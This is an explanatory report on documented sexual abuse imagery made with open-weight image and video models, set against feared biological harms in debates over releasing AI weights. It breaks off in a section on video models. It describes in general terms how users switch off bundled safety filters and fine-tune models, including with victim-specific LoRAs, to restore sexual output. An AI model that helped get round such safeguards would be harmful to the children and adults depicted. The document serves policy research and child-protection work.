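# Documented Abuse from Open Image Models and Feared Biological Catastrophes in Arguments over AI Release

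## What are open image models, and what is the dispute about?

An open image model is a program that turns written descriptions into pictures and whose learned parameters anyone can download and run. The best known is Stable Diffusion, which Stability AI released in August 2022. *Evaluation without Generation* (2026), a paper on screening models for signs that they have been specialised for abuse, lists it alongside the image generator FLUX and the video generator Wan. People use such models for illustration, design and research, but some have also used them to make sexual images of children, and of adults who did not consent.

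Developers also publish the parameters of language models, the text systems behind chatbots. The main worry about publishing these has been that a capable model could help someone build a biological weapon. Nobody has recorded a biological attack that involved such help. The dispute is over whether this feared harm should count for more than the recorded abuse from image models, and whether it actually has.

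### How a diffusion model makes a picture

Most current image generators are diffusion models. Developers train one on a huge collection of captioned pictures, and the training task is an odd one: they take a picture, mix in a known amount of random noise, and have a neural network guess what the noise was. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, worked out the version behind Stable Diffusion. Slightly simplified, training makes this quantity as small as possible, averaged over many pictures:

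‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, y)‖²

Here z_t is the noisy picture, t the stage of noising, y the caption, ε the added noise, and ε_θ the network's estimate of that noise. θ is the network's adjustable numbers, often billions of them, which are called the model's weights. After each batch of estimates, the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make the next estimates more accurate. By the end of training, the weights encode what the model has learned.

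To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise. The network estimates the noise, the program removes some of it, and they repeat this, often dozens of times, until a clean image is left. The user's prompt guides every step. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) describes how the system splits the prompt into small pieces, matches them to visual concepts from its training pictures, and shapes the emerging image to fit.

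Before 2021, the strongest diffusion models worked directly on pixels. Rombach and colleagues estimated that training one took 150 to 1,000 days on a single high-end graphics chip. They greatly reduced the computation needed for both training and use by compressing each picture first, adding and removing noise in the compressed version, and expanding the result at the end. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) noted in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that by early 2024 many prominent text-to-image models could run on an iPhone or a MacBook. People can run these models without a data centre or an account with a provider.

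### What changes when the weights are public

A closed model's weights stay on the developer's servers, and users send in prompts and get back pictures or text. Users of an open-weight model can download the weights themselves. *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) describes a gradient of access, from models that nobody outside the company can use, through web and programming access, to models released with their weights, code and training data. The most important distinction is whether the weights can be downloaded. If they can, the model counts as open-weight even if its licence forbids some uses and its training data stays secret, which is why "open source" is usually the wrong name for it.

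Crossing that line takes three powers away from the developer.

The first is the power to filter. A closed service can refuse a prompt or block an output, but someone who runs the model at home can switch off the filter that came with it. Safeguards inside the weights, such as those created by keeping sexual material out of the training data, are harder to remove, though Ó Ciardha and colleagues note that further training can undo these as well.

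The developer also stops seeing what people do with the model. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) mentions some traces that remain: download counts, declared links between models, and the sample images that people upload to hosting sites. But uploaders supply many of these signals themselves and can falsify them, and the signals disappear once a model moves to a private forum or messaging channel.

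Release is permanent because nobody can recall the copies already on people's disks. Hosting sites can still delete a model, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a significant barrier to casual users. Some developers have made recall impossible from the first day. In 2023, the French company Mistral released one of its language models over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol with no central point of control. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) cites that case in the *Background* chapter of its 2024 report on open weights.

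Closed models can be misused too. Users get around their safeguards with cleverly worded prompts, and some providers barely moderate at all. Open weights also have legitimate uses. Researchers can inspect the model, a hospital can use it without sending patient data to a third party, and small firms can build on work they could never pay for. Kapoor and colleagues trace the benefits and the dangers to the same properties, which is a large part of why the dispute is hard to settle.

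### Fine-tuning and LoRA

Anyone who has the weights can train them further. Fine-tuning gives a finished model another, much smaller round of training on chosen examples, so that its output shifts toward, for example, a house style, a product or a face. In its original form, fine-tuning changes all of the weights and produces a new file as large as the old one.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, removed most of that expense. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) devised it for language models in *LoRA*, and users of image models adopted it later. The method leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to add to them. For example, if one layer of the network is a grid W of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it holds a million numbers. LoRA replaces W with W + BA, where B is a tall, thin grid and A is a short, wide one. If B has four columns and A has four rows, they hold 8,000 numbers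 in total, and training changes only those. On GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues reduced the file needed for each customised version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

According to Mai and colleagues, a LoRA, an add-on to a base model, can be trained with a few images on consumer hardware and shared separately from the model. Users download LoRAs from platforms such as Civitai and Hugging Face and combine them. Most uses are innocent, but *Evaluation without Generation* reports that offenders have made LoRAs that adapt a general model to produce abuse images, some of them targeting a particular child. Platforms have trouble spotting these files because the uploader's description may be false and generating a test image may itself be a crime, as Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026) explain in *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*.

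This also changes what a safety test can show. A tester who types prompts into a closed model does roughly what a misuser would do. The same test on an open model doesn't cover the modified versions people will make later, and *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) identifies this gap in how developers evaluate open models.

### Names for the harms

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) depicts the sexual abuse of anyone under eighteen. AI CSAM is such material made wholly or partly with generative AI. It ranges from altered photographs of real children to scenes with no real child in them, which some legal definitions also cover. Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) is sexual imagery of an adult made or shared without that person's consent, whereas consent is irrelevant to whether material is CSAM. Mai and colleagues stress that NCII requires a real and identifiable person while CSAM may not, a difference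 that matters in court.

In the debate over release, marginal risk means the danger that publishing a model adds to what closed models and older tools already make possible. If a search engine gives the same answer, the model adds no marginal risk. NTIA's definition also requires the danger to exceed what already-published models pose, since no rule can unpublish them. But Bengio and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each adding a small, acceptable risk, can add up to a large increase that nobody approved.

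Uplift is the measured improvement in a person's ability to do a harmful task when a model helps. A researcher gives one group the model and another group only the internet, sets both the same task, and compares the results. Because it is illegal to have volunteers make a weapon, biological studies use harmless substitute tasks, such as growing low-risk bacteria. A high score on a virology exam shows what a model knows, but it is not uplift because the exam does not test what a novice could do in a laboratory with the model's help.

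The dispute depends on the distinction between documented and prospective harm. A documented harm is one that someone has recorded happening to identifiable victims. People infer prospective harms, which have not happened, from what models can do, from experiments, and from reasoning about who might want to misuse them. Concern about a prospective harm can still have some basis. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all put extra safeguards on new models because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to a novice weapon-maker. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026) treats a major AI-assisted cyber, biological or chemical attack as a credible concern, but one that has not happened yet.

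There is also good reason not to require victims before restricting a model. NTIA observed that the evidence that would justify a restriction may arrive only after the model's release, when restriction no longer works. Abuse from image models, for example, is now well documented, but no one can recall the weights used to produce it.

### The puzzle

People have used open image models to abuse others in documented cases, while the argument for withholding another class of model is based mainly on fear of a biological catastrophe that has not occurred.

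Researchers noticed the mismatch as early as December 2023, when Bommasani and colleagues reviewed the dangers attributed to open models and found the evidence on biological weapons weak, but the harms from AI-made CSAM and NCII better documented. Two months later an overlapping team, Kapoor and colleagues, wrote of "clear, demonstrated harm" from NCII and judged the research on biological weapons insufficient to establish how much open models add to the risk. The biological findings are now dated, since language models have improved enormously and newer experiments exist, while the evidence of harm from CSAM and NCII has grown stronger.

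The public safety chapter of NTIA's July 2024 report to the White House covered two dangers: cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sexual imagery appears instead in the chapter on policy approaches, as an example of a harm that a poorly targeted restriction would miss.

The dispute of summer 2026 shows much the same ordering. On 24 July, a group of companies including Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and Black Forest Labs, which makes FLUX, published a letter in favour of open weights, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Three days later, in *Our position on open-weights models*, Anthropic's chief executive denied suspicions that his company wanted a ban and called open models "that don't have dangerous capabilities" a public good (Amodei, 2026). Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) still describes Anthropic as the industry's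 clearest public sceptic of open weights at the frontier, citing the company's concern that nobody can revoke or update them. Nvidia replied that misuse is not unique to open systems.

In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander lists child pornography and harassment among the crimes that open weights could aid. He then discusses hacking, bioterrorism and AI takeover in detail, but never returns to child pornography or harassment. One essay is limited evidence, but this one is fairly representative of the dispute. It also shows that the case for withholding weights now rests on hacking as well as biological risk.

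The possible explanations fall into three broad groups, and more than one may be true.

Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be, so a small chance of an engineered pandemic can outweigh a less severe harm that is certain. For example, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a million deaths has the same expected toll as a thousand certain deaths. But nobody knows the real probability of such a pandemic, and there is no obvious common unit for comparing a child's abuse with a death in an epidemic.

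Another explanation is that no one ever weighed the two harms against each other and chose between them. Policymakers drew their categories around large, expensive models, and image generators are small. NTIA noted that the models behind AI CSAM and NCII have far fewer than the ten billion parameters at which its official category began, and Bommasani and colleagues made the same complaint about proposals to license models by computing power. Mai and colleagues attribute the shortage of technical research on image abuse to conflicting legal definitions, legal barriers to testing and the toll on researchers' welfare.

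The premise may also be partly wrong, because documented abuse did lead to rules, though not to rules about releasing language models. Britain's Crime and Policing Act 2026 made it an offence to create or supply image generators intended for child abuse, and the US TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 gives platforms 48 hours to act on a valid request to remove intimate images. The British offence depends on the maker's intent, so it would seem not to cover a general-purpose model that someone else later adapts for abuse. Researchers may also see the two problems as different in kind. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has a section on each. In biology, the goal is to keep dangerous capabilities out of novices' hands. In image abuse, the science is "comparatively mature", but the field still lacks common standards, adoption, and safeguards that people cannot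 easily remove.

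## What abuse from open image models has been documented?

Researchers began recording this abuse within a year of Stable Diffusion's release. In June 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory and Thorn, a child-safety non-profit, jointly published *Generative ML and CSAM*. In it, Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff (2023) found that hobbyists working on open models had made AI pornography steadily more realistic, and that people were already using the same models and techniques to make child sexual abuse material (CSAM). They expected images indistinguishable from photographs to be common "in the very near future".

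About four months later, in October 2023, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds CSAM online and works to get it removed, reported that even its trained analysts could not tell the most convincing AI images from photographs. In the same report, *How AI is being abused to create child sexual abuse imagery* (2023), the IWF complained that debate about regulating AI centred on hypothetical dangers such as synthetic viruses and superintelligence, whereas this abuse was "happening now".

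### Abuse photographs in the training data

Stability AI had trained Stable Diffusion partly on LAION-5B, a public list of more than five billion links to captioned images on the web. After the Stanford and Thorn report, its lead author, David Thiel, tried to measure how much CSAM those links led to (*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, 2023).

His team did this without looking at any abuse images, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*. They relied mainly on PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool that reduces a picture to a kind of fingerprint and compares it with those of known abuse images. PhotoDNA can't catch images that nobody has catalogued, so the team also searched the dataset for the pictures most similar to each match. MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing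 Child Sexual Abuse* reports that 27 PhotoDNA matches in one segment of the data led to 2,773 further results. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection then confirmed matches where it could.

404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* reports a final count of 3,226 suspected child sexual abuse images in the dataset, of which outside bodies verified 1,008. The other 2,218 are unconfirmed but not necessarily false alarms.

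Even the higher figure is less than one link in 1.5 million, and Thiel did not claim that these images explain why the models can produce CSAM. A model that has learned what children look like and what sexual activity looks like can combine the two. He thought the abuse images probably still had some influence, especially where the dataset held many copies of one picture, which reinforced the likeness of a particular victim. The audit's firmest result is that developers had built a popular product using a dataset that included photographs of these victims' abuse. LAION, the non-profit behind the list, withdrew it and later published a cleaned version. 404 Media reports that LAION's leaders had known since 2021 that CSAM might be in their data.

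### What British analysts counted

The IWF learns of material from public reports and from its analysts' own searches. For the 2023 report, analysts searched for material themselves, collecting every AI image that users posted in September 2023 to one forum on the dark web, a part of the internet that people reach through special software that hides who they are. They did the same on that forum the next spring for *What has changed in the AI CSAM landscape?* (2024).

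| | September 2023 | 9 March to 7 April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI images posted | 20,254 | 13,906 |
| Images assessed | 11,108 | 12,148 |
| Criminal and realistic | 2,562 | 2,985 |
| Criminal but not realistic (cartoons, for example) | 416 | 527 |
| Realistic criminal images in Category A | 22% | 32% |
| AI videos posted | 0 | 9 |

Category A is the gravest of three classes in British sentencing. It covers penetrative sexual activity, sexual activity with an animal, and sadism.

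The first column is easy to misread because the IWF's 27% is the criminal share of the images it assessed, and in the first study it assessed only those that looked most likely to be criminal. Ó Ciardha and colleagues mistakenly apply the 27% to all of the roughly 20,000 images posted, which nearly doubles the number of criminal images. About 15% of all images posted were criminal in the first study, and about 25% in the second. Many of the other images were still sexual in some way. In the second study, analysts judged 42% of the non-criminal images of children to be exploitative.

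Both studies cover a single forum whose users preferred images of girls and milder material. A handful of prolific users had posted much of what the analysts saw, so the results could have been noticeably different if one of them had left or changed habits. The studies show that people were making and sharing thousands of these images, but they are a poor basis for estimating how much existed elsewhere.

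Across all of its work, the IWF confirmed realistic AI CSAM in 42 reports in 2023, according to its *AI-generated child sexual abuse* page, then in 193 in 2024 and 491 in 2025. Most reports concern a single webpage. The number of images and videos rose much less from 2024 to 2025, by 14.6%. *Harm without limits*, published by the IWF in March 2026, gives 8,029 for 2025, and a two-year total of 15,036 in the IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* implies 7,007 for 2024.

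Within that total, videos rose from 13 to 3,443. The IWF's headline figure is this 26,385% increase, which mostly reflects how few videos it had found the year before. Subtracting the videos from each year's total shows that still images fell by about a third, from 6,994 to 4,586. Several open video models came out in 2025, and IWF analysts say they saw people switch from stills to video, although the IWF doesn't formally record this. The IWF also acknowledges that the video count depends partly on where its analysts searched and what the public reported.

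The increase in severity is harder to attribute to where analysts searched. In September 2023, 22% of the AI images on the forum were in Category A, close to the 20% for all CSAM the IWF had assessed in 2022. In 2025, 65% of AI videos were in Category A, compared with 43% of other criminal videos. The IWF concludes that offenders are using AI to make more extreme scenes. Better generators may also explain part of the increase, since early ones were bad at drawing several people interacting and later ones do it well.

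Girls appear in 97% of the AI images from 2025 in which analysts recorded the child's sex.

Image counts leave out the models that offenders share for making the images. In 2024 the IWF found one user sharing links to fine-tuned models of 128 named victims of child sexual abuse. In December 2025 its analysts found 202 models on a single forum, some of which reproduced the likenesses of known victims, child actors and child sports stars. Offenders have also made a model of a girl the IWF calls Olivia, whose abuser recorded his abuse of her between the ages of three and eight. The police rescued her long ago and she is now in her twenties, but anyone who downloads the model can make new images of her.

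In 2023, only 220 of the IWF's 392,660 reports (0.06%) contained AI content of any kind, and in 2026 the IWF still described AI CSAM as a relatively small share of what it sees. Analysts label an image as AI-made only when its source or embedded data indicates this, so some of the most realistic AI images are probably counted as non-AI.

The IWF also cannot see encrypted private networks or computers that never go online, and an open image model works on either. Its figures for the ordinary web reflect who reports to it. Between April and September 2024, 99% of the AI material it confirmed was on publicly accessible sites, according to *Public exposure to 'chilling' AI child sexual abuse images and videos increases*. But 78% of the reports of that material came from members of the public, who rarely visit dark-web forums.

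### What the American figures contain

US law requires companies that become aware of suspected CSAM on their services to report it to the CyberTipline, which is run by the non-profit National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). In 2023, NCMEC began tracking reports linked to generative AI. It received 4,700 that year and 67,000 in 2024, according to its *Generative AI* page, and 1.5 million in 2025, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*.

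Most of that increase came from Amazon scanning its AI training data, not from people making new images. In July 2025 the *New York Times* reported that the CyberTipline had received 485,000 AI-related reports in six months, under a headline about AI images flooding the internet. Amazon had sent 380,000 of them, none of which concerned AI-generated material. According to Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, Bloomberg's reporters discovered in January 2026 that Amazon had been reporting apparent matches between its training data and known abuse photographs.

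Riana Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, traces the confusion to a checkbox on the reporting form labelled "Generative AI". A company might tick it because a user generated an abuse image, someone typed a prompt asking for one, or an old photograph turned up in training data. A press release for a Senate bill repeated the mistaken reading. Many of Amazon's reports may not have involved CSAM. The Star's *Amazon found 'high volume' of child sex abuse material in AI training data* (2026) reports that the company said it had set its scanner to be over-inclusive and that this produced a high percentage of false positives.

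NCMEC has since published a breakdown for the whole of 2025. All its figures are minimums.

| What the report concerned | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon's scans of training data | 1,100,000 |
| CSAM that other companies found in training data | 12,000 |
| Users making or possessing AI CSAM | 7,000 |
| Users trying to make it from an uploaded file and a text prompt | 30,000 |
| Users engaging with or altering a CSAM file through AI, with no text prompt | 145,000 |
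| Other exploitation, such as through chatbots | 3,000 |
| A link to AI, but too little information to say what | 200,000 |

Scans of training data therefore make up roughly three-quarters of the 1.5 million reports. NCMEC counts 182,000 reports in the three rows about users making, attempting to make or possessing material, which is less than 1% of the 21.3 million reports it received that year about all kinds of child exploitation. Most of the 182,000 involve people putting an existing abuse file into an AI tool, so even this smaller figure is not a count of new images.

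Excluding Amazon's, there were about 400,000 reports related to AI CSAM in 2025, six times the total for 2024, though half of them are too vague to interpret. Pfefferkorn's conclusion from the early 2025 figures, that there had never been a massive increase in AI CSAM, is therefore a little too strong.

NCMEC's count of victims is smaller but easier to interpret. Since 2023, NCMEC has classified more than 158,000 images and videos as AI CSAM, and more than 275 victims of this material have been identified.

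Companies can report only what passes through their own systems, so the CyberTipline mainly measures misuse of online services. Someone who runs an open model at home leaves nothing for a company to report unless they upload the results. The American figures are therefore least complete for the kind of use that open weights make possible.

### Classmates, adults and "nudify" services

Surveys can reach victims whose images never reach a hotline. The largest recent one, by UNICEF, the anti-exploitation network ECPAT and Interpol, covered 11 countries. According to the IWF's 2026 report, it found that at least 1.2 million children said someone had turned images of them into sexual deepfakes in the past year. In some of the countries, this was one child in 25. The 1.2 million must be a projection from samples to whole populations, and children may not always know what someone has done with their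 photographs. Even so, the figure is far larger than any hotline's count of identified victims, which suggests that most of this abuse is never reported to the authorities.

Much of the abuse seems to happen between classmates. In a survey by Thorn, one in ten minors said they knew of peers who had used AI to make explicit images of other children. The UK Safer Internet Centre found that 12% of 13- to 17-year-olds had seen people their age use AI to make sexual images of others. Respondents were reporting what other people did, so several may have described the same incident, and neither figure measures what share of children have been victims.

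In Spain in 2023, 20 girls aged 11 to 17 came forward as victims of fake nudes, and investigators linked 11 boys to making or spreading the images. A pupil at a Romanian high school made fake nudes of 11 classmates. The worst known case was in South Korea in 2024, where networks on the messaging service Telegram circulated thousands of deepfakes of people from the military and from more than 200 schools and universities. According to the IWF, 92% of the victims were teenagers or in their twenties, and more than 80% of those arrested were teenagers.

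The South Korean case also provides some of the best evidence about adults, whose abuse is much less well documented. The IWF and NCMEC count only material involving children, so neither provides a running total for NCII. According to the IWF's 2024 report, most deepfake videos are pornographic, and celebrities feature in the majority of those on the largest deepfake sites, some of which draw millions of visitors a month. This shows that the audience is large, but not how many women without a public profile have been targeted.

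The usual tool in the school cases is a "nudify" service, a website or app that takes an ordinary photograph of a clothed person and returns a fake nude. Some now produce sexual videos as well. In 2024 the IWF wrote that two of the biggest services, which had since blocked British users, had amassed millions of users between them. User numbers are a loose guide to harm, because one user may make images of a whole class and another may make none. Complaints come closer to measuring it, and between April 2023 and March 2024, 21 members of the public reported nudify sites to the IWF, across 15 web domains.

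Children also report such images through Report Remove, a British service that lets under-18s ask for sexual images of themselves to be taken off the internet. In 21% of its cases, someone had digitally altered the picture, with AI or by other means. Some of these children were being blackmailed. Thorn and NCMEC studied reports of financial sexual extortion, in which a criminal threatens to publish sexual images unless the child pays, and found fabricated images in 11% of the cases where they could identify the tactics. NCMEC knows of at least three dozen American boys who have killed themselves after this kind of extortion, but it does not say how many of those cases involved AI.

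Few of these figures separate open models from closed ones. Most nudify services run on someone else's server, and people have also made sexual images with Grok, a closed chatbot. But the IWF's analysts report that offenders who make CSAM prefer open tools.

### Does synthetic material harm anyone?

Some people argue that an AI image of abuse has no victim because no abuse took place. Ó Ciardha and colleagues trace the careful version of this argument to the philosophers Moen and Sterri, who wrote in 2018, four years before Stable Diffusion's release. In this version, making and viewing the material may not be harmful in itself if no real child is involved, and it might even prevent some real abuse if it gives people who are attracted to children an alternative. Outright defences of this position are rare in academic journals, but Ó Ciardha and colleagues say a weaker form of it has led some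 people in technology companies to treat AI material as a low priority.

Their main reply is that the premise is often false, because real children are involved when an offender bases an image on a known victim, alters a photograph from social media, or makes a fake nude of a classmate. Some image models were also trained on a dataset containing photographs of real abuse. The philosophers' argument does not address these cases, which have the best evidence of harm.

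Part of that evidence predates generative AI. In 2017 the Canadian Centre for Child Protection surveyed survivors whose abusers had recorded them. Nearly 70% constantly feared that someone who had seen the images would recognise them, and 30% said this had already happened. Two-thirds named the endless circulation of the images as a central source of their trauma. AI adds new images to those already circulating. Megan, a survivor whose story the IWF retells, fears that altered pictures could make it look as though she had enjoyed the abuse.

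Evidence about children who were not physically abused is newer and is mostly testimony. A girl whose classmates made fake nudes of her when she was 14 described "the same shame and the same guilt" as with a real photograph. Thorn found that 84% of teenagers and young adults believe such images cause real harm to the person depicted, though this measures opinion, not injury. Ó Ciardha and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows whether AI CSAM causes a distinct pattern of trauma.

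AI-generated images of children who do not exist can take police time away from protecting real children, because police have to work out whether there is someone to rescue. Worse, an investigator may dismiss a photograph of ongoing abuse as AI-generated. The IWF's chief executive writes that analysts can often recognise a synthetic image only because they know the victim and that the event never happened. Offenders have also discussed using AI to disguise faces and rooms in genuine recordings.

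The main disagreement is over how the material affects its viewers. Ó Ciardha and colleagues argue that it could make abuse seem normal, draw in people who would otherwise hold back, and lead some users towards more extreme material or children. They reject the comparison with supervised drug treatment, in which someone controls the dose, because people use AI CSAM privately and in unlimited amounts.

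The data on whether viewing CSAM leads to sexual offences are suggestive at best. In a survey of 5,171 CSAM users by the Finnish group Protect Children, 44% said that viewing it had made them think about contacting a child, and 37% said they had tried to. The IWF treats such results as showing a clear link. But the respondents were volunteers, the survey was about CSAM in general, and people already inclined to approach children may watch more of it. Some studies of whole populations found fewer sexual offences where pornography, including CSAM, became easier to get, but they are just as hard to interpret because so much else was changing at the same time.

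Nobody has shown that wholly synthetic material either increases or reduces abuse by the people who view it. Ó Ciardha and colleagues say that calling it harmless requires "extraordinary evidence". They allow that some carefully controlled synthetic material, distinct from AI CSAM and not based on any real child, might help certain people avoid offending, but an open model on a private computer offers no such control.

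## How much of the abuse comes from publishing the weights?

Someone who makes an abusive picture with an open model might otherwise have made a similar one with a closed service or photo-editing software. Even a complete count of such pictures would therefore not show how many resulted from publishing the weights. Researchers would have to compare that count with the number of abusive pictures people would have made if the weights had stayed private, which they can only estimate.

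Nobody has been able to say what percentage of the abuse comes from publishing the weights. The case that openness matters is strongest for models tailored to a particular victim and for offenders who want to avoid detection by the police. It is weaker for the casual undressing of people in photographs, which has also been done on a huge scale with a closed model.

### Six steps for judging marginal risk

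Kapoor and colleagues borrowed their method from computer security, where analysts work out who might attack a system, how they would do it, and what defenses already exist. The method has six steps, which they worked through using NCII as an example.

An analyst first identifies the threat by naming both the misuse and the people likely to attempt it. For NCII, these are mostly individuals, or groups organised on sites such as Reddit and Telegram, who alter pictures of people they know or of public figures.

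Steps two and three describe the risks and defences that would exist without open models. The risk was already considerable, since people had faked nudes in Photoshop for years, and by 2020 users of a single Telegram bot had made more than 100,000 sexualised images of women with older, cruder software. Defences were weak. The software ran on ordinary computers and had spread widely, so the best remaining option was to remove the images from social media, with help from schemes such as Stop NCII, which coordinates removals across platforms.

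Step four assesses the marginal risk, and Kapoor and colleagues identified two ways that open models add to it. First, anyone can fine-tune an open model to reproduce a specific person and then share the result, which people who could not have made a convincing fake in Photoshop can use. Second, users of an open model can easily get round limits on sexual images of real people, which a closed provider can enforce.

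The fifth step is to judge how hard it would be to defend against the added risk. Many image models run on a phone or laptop, so the team considered it infeasible to stop general-purpose models from spreading, but they thought it feasible and justified to act against models tailored for NCII and against the images themselves. *Are open foundation models actually more risky than closed ones?*, a blog post about the team's earlier policy brief, gives the example of Civitai, where users had offered bounties for models that make sexual images of real people. Shutting down such a marketplace would probably achieve more than restricting the underlying models.

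Finally, the analyst states the uncertainties and assumptions. Future models may have robust safeguards, but people will keep misusing the models already released, and moderation on large sites may push these users to small or encrypted platforms. The team concluded that open models posed "considerable marginal risk" of NCII and that good defences would be hard to find.

The result of such an analysis depends on the baseline. The same model can enable much more abuse than Photoshop does but little more than a careless closed service does, and Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed releases are safe. Their method also can't determine whether to publish a model, because it includes no way to weigh the risks against the benefits.

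### How seven earlier studies scored

Kapoor and colleagues then picked seven earlier studies, one for each kind of misuse that people had attributed to open models, and scored them on the six steps.

| Misuse studied | Steps fully addressed | Partly addressed | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child sexual abuse material | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Scams using cloned voices | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Disinformation | 2 | 2 | 2 |
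| NCII | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Scam emails tailored to the recipient | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Biological weapons | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Cyberattacks | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Only the 2023 study of CSAM by the Stanford Internet Observatory and Thorn was complete. It found that photorealistic computer-generated material made up less than 1% of the total on forums where people shared CSAM and that most of this material came from Stable Diffusion, and it explained why defences such as watermarks fail when users can edit the software. The 1% figure shows that the problem was still small when the study appeared, which makes the later growth easier to interpret. It is not quite a baseline for a world without open models, because Stable Diffusion had been released ten months earlier.

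The NCII study, by Santiago Lakatos, found that open image models were behind the growing use of "nudify" services. Lakatos did not compare open models with closed ones or Photoshop, so the study received only a partial score for marginal risk. His finding still matters for the causal question because a nudify site looks like a closed service to its users, but if the operator runs an open model, the abuse depends on published weights.

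The biological study by Gopal and colleagues clearly described the threat that people without training could obtain a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. But it did not compare the help a model gives with what the same people could find on the internet, or examine how someone might attempt such an attack without a model.

Kapoor and colleagues stress that an incomplete analysis may still be correct, but it can't show on its own that open models increase the risk. Seven studies are also a small sample, and counting steps treats every step as equally important, although the fourth matters most for deciding whether to publish the weights.

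The idea of judging openness by marginal risk soon became widely accepted, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). But the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that most evaluations still do not systematically compare open models with existing tools and closed models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the risk that open models add over closed ones as unclear. Both papers discuss open models in general, and there is more evidence about image models.

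### DALL-E 2 and the first Stable Diffusion

In 2022 two companies released, in very different ways, image generators that could produce convincing pictures from text. OpenAI kept the weights of DALL-E 2 private. It also tried to remove explicit pictures from the training data, blocked sexual prompts, and at first admitted users gradually from a waiting list.

Stability AI published the weights of several versions of Stable Diffusion 1.x between August and October. It had trained them on a fairly indiscriminate collection of web pictures, including pornography and, as David Thiel's audit later indicated, some photographs of child abuse. The company supplied a safety filter, but users easily got round it. Kapoor and colleagues describe how pornography made with offshoots of the model quickly spread across the internet. Some of it resembled real people who had not consented. Stable Diffusion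 1.x became the main tool for making NCII.

The two models differed in their training data as well as in their openness, and either difference could have produced the result. A model trained on little pornography is bad at generating it, whether or not its weights are public. To separate the two possible causes, researchers needed an open model with filtered training data, and Stability AI soon released one.

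### Three generations of Stable Diffusion

Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022, on part of the same image collection, using an automated filter to remove adult content. It again made the weights public. Users complained on Reddit that the new version was poor at nudity, celebrities and artists' styles, and some wrote that people had abandoned it because it could not produce sexual images. The company released the next major version, SDXL, in July 2023 and did not say how much sexual material the training data contained.

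Researchers who study safeguards for open models later used this sequence as a rough natural experiment, in a paper they first circulated in December 2025 and have since revised. They counted the fine-tuned models that Civitai users had built on each generation and how many were tagged for sexual content. The last row below is each count divided by its ratio.

| | SD 1.x | SD 2.x | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
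| First release | August 2022 | November 2022 | July 2023 |
| Filtering of adult content from training data | Little or none | Yes | Undisclosed |
| Models tagged as sexual | 37,075 | 186 | 19,015 |
| Ratio of sexual to other models | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| Other models (approximate) | 76,000 | 930 | 28,000 |

Between the first generation and the second, SD 2.x, the number of sexual models fell by 99.5%, but the number of other models also fell by almost 99%. The drop in sexual models is therefore weak evidence that the filter worked, because an unpopular base model will have few sexual variants whatever its training data.

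The ratios are a fairer test because they allow for popularity. For every 100 other models, users made 49 sexual ones from SD 1.x, 20 from SD 2.x and 69 from SDXL. Relative to its overall use, the filtered SD 2.x had about 60% fewer sexual variants than SD 1.x, a large reduction but much smaller than the raw counts suggest. The researchers also searched Civitai for sexual images and found at least 179,345 results for SD 1.x, 300,000 for SDXL and only 128 for SD 2.x, but they give no ratios for these, so the counts don't allow for popularity.

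Even the ratios are hard to interpret. They could understate the effect of filtering, because if people avoided SD 2.x for its poor nudes, the filter also caused some of the fall in total use, which the ratios leave out. But Stability AI had also changed the component that interprets prompts, which gave users other reasons to dislike the new version. SDXL is a weak test of what happens when a developer stops filtering, since nobody outside Stability AI knows whether the company did stop. The tags are also imperfect, because a model tagged as sexual may be for drawing cartoons or invented adults rather than for making NCII.

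All three generations had open weights, so the comparison is about training data and can't show what openness contributes. It does suggest that the amount of abuse that follows from publishing weights isn't fixed. A developer can publish a model that is worse at making sexual images. Users can restore that ability by fine-tuning, but this takes pictures, computing time and some skill.

### Open video models

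Developers faced the same choice again when open video generators became convincing. The researchers who made the Stable Diffusion comparison examined ten of these generators in November 2025. They counted how often people mentioned each one in six large Reddit communities, three of them devoted to sexual content, and searched Civitai and an archive of its models. They divided each generator's share of the sexual results by its share of the rest, so a score above 1 means the generator is over-represented in sexual use.

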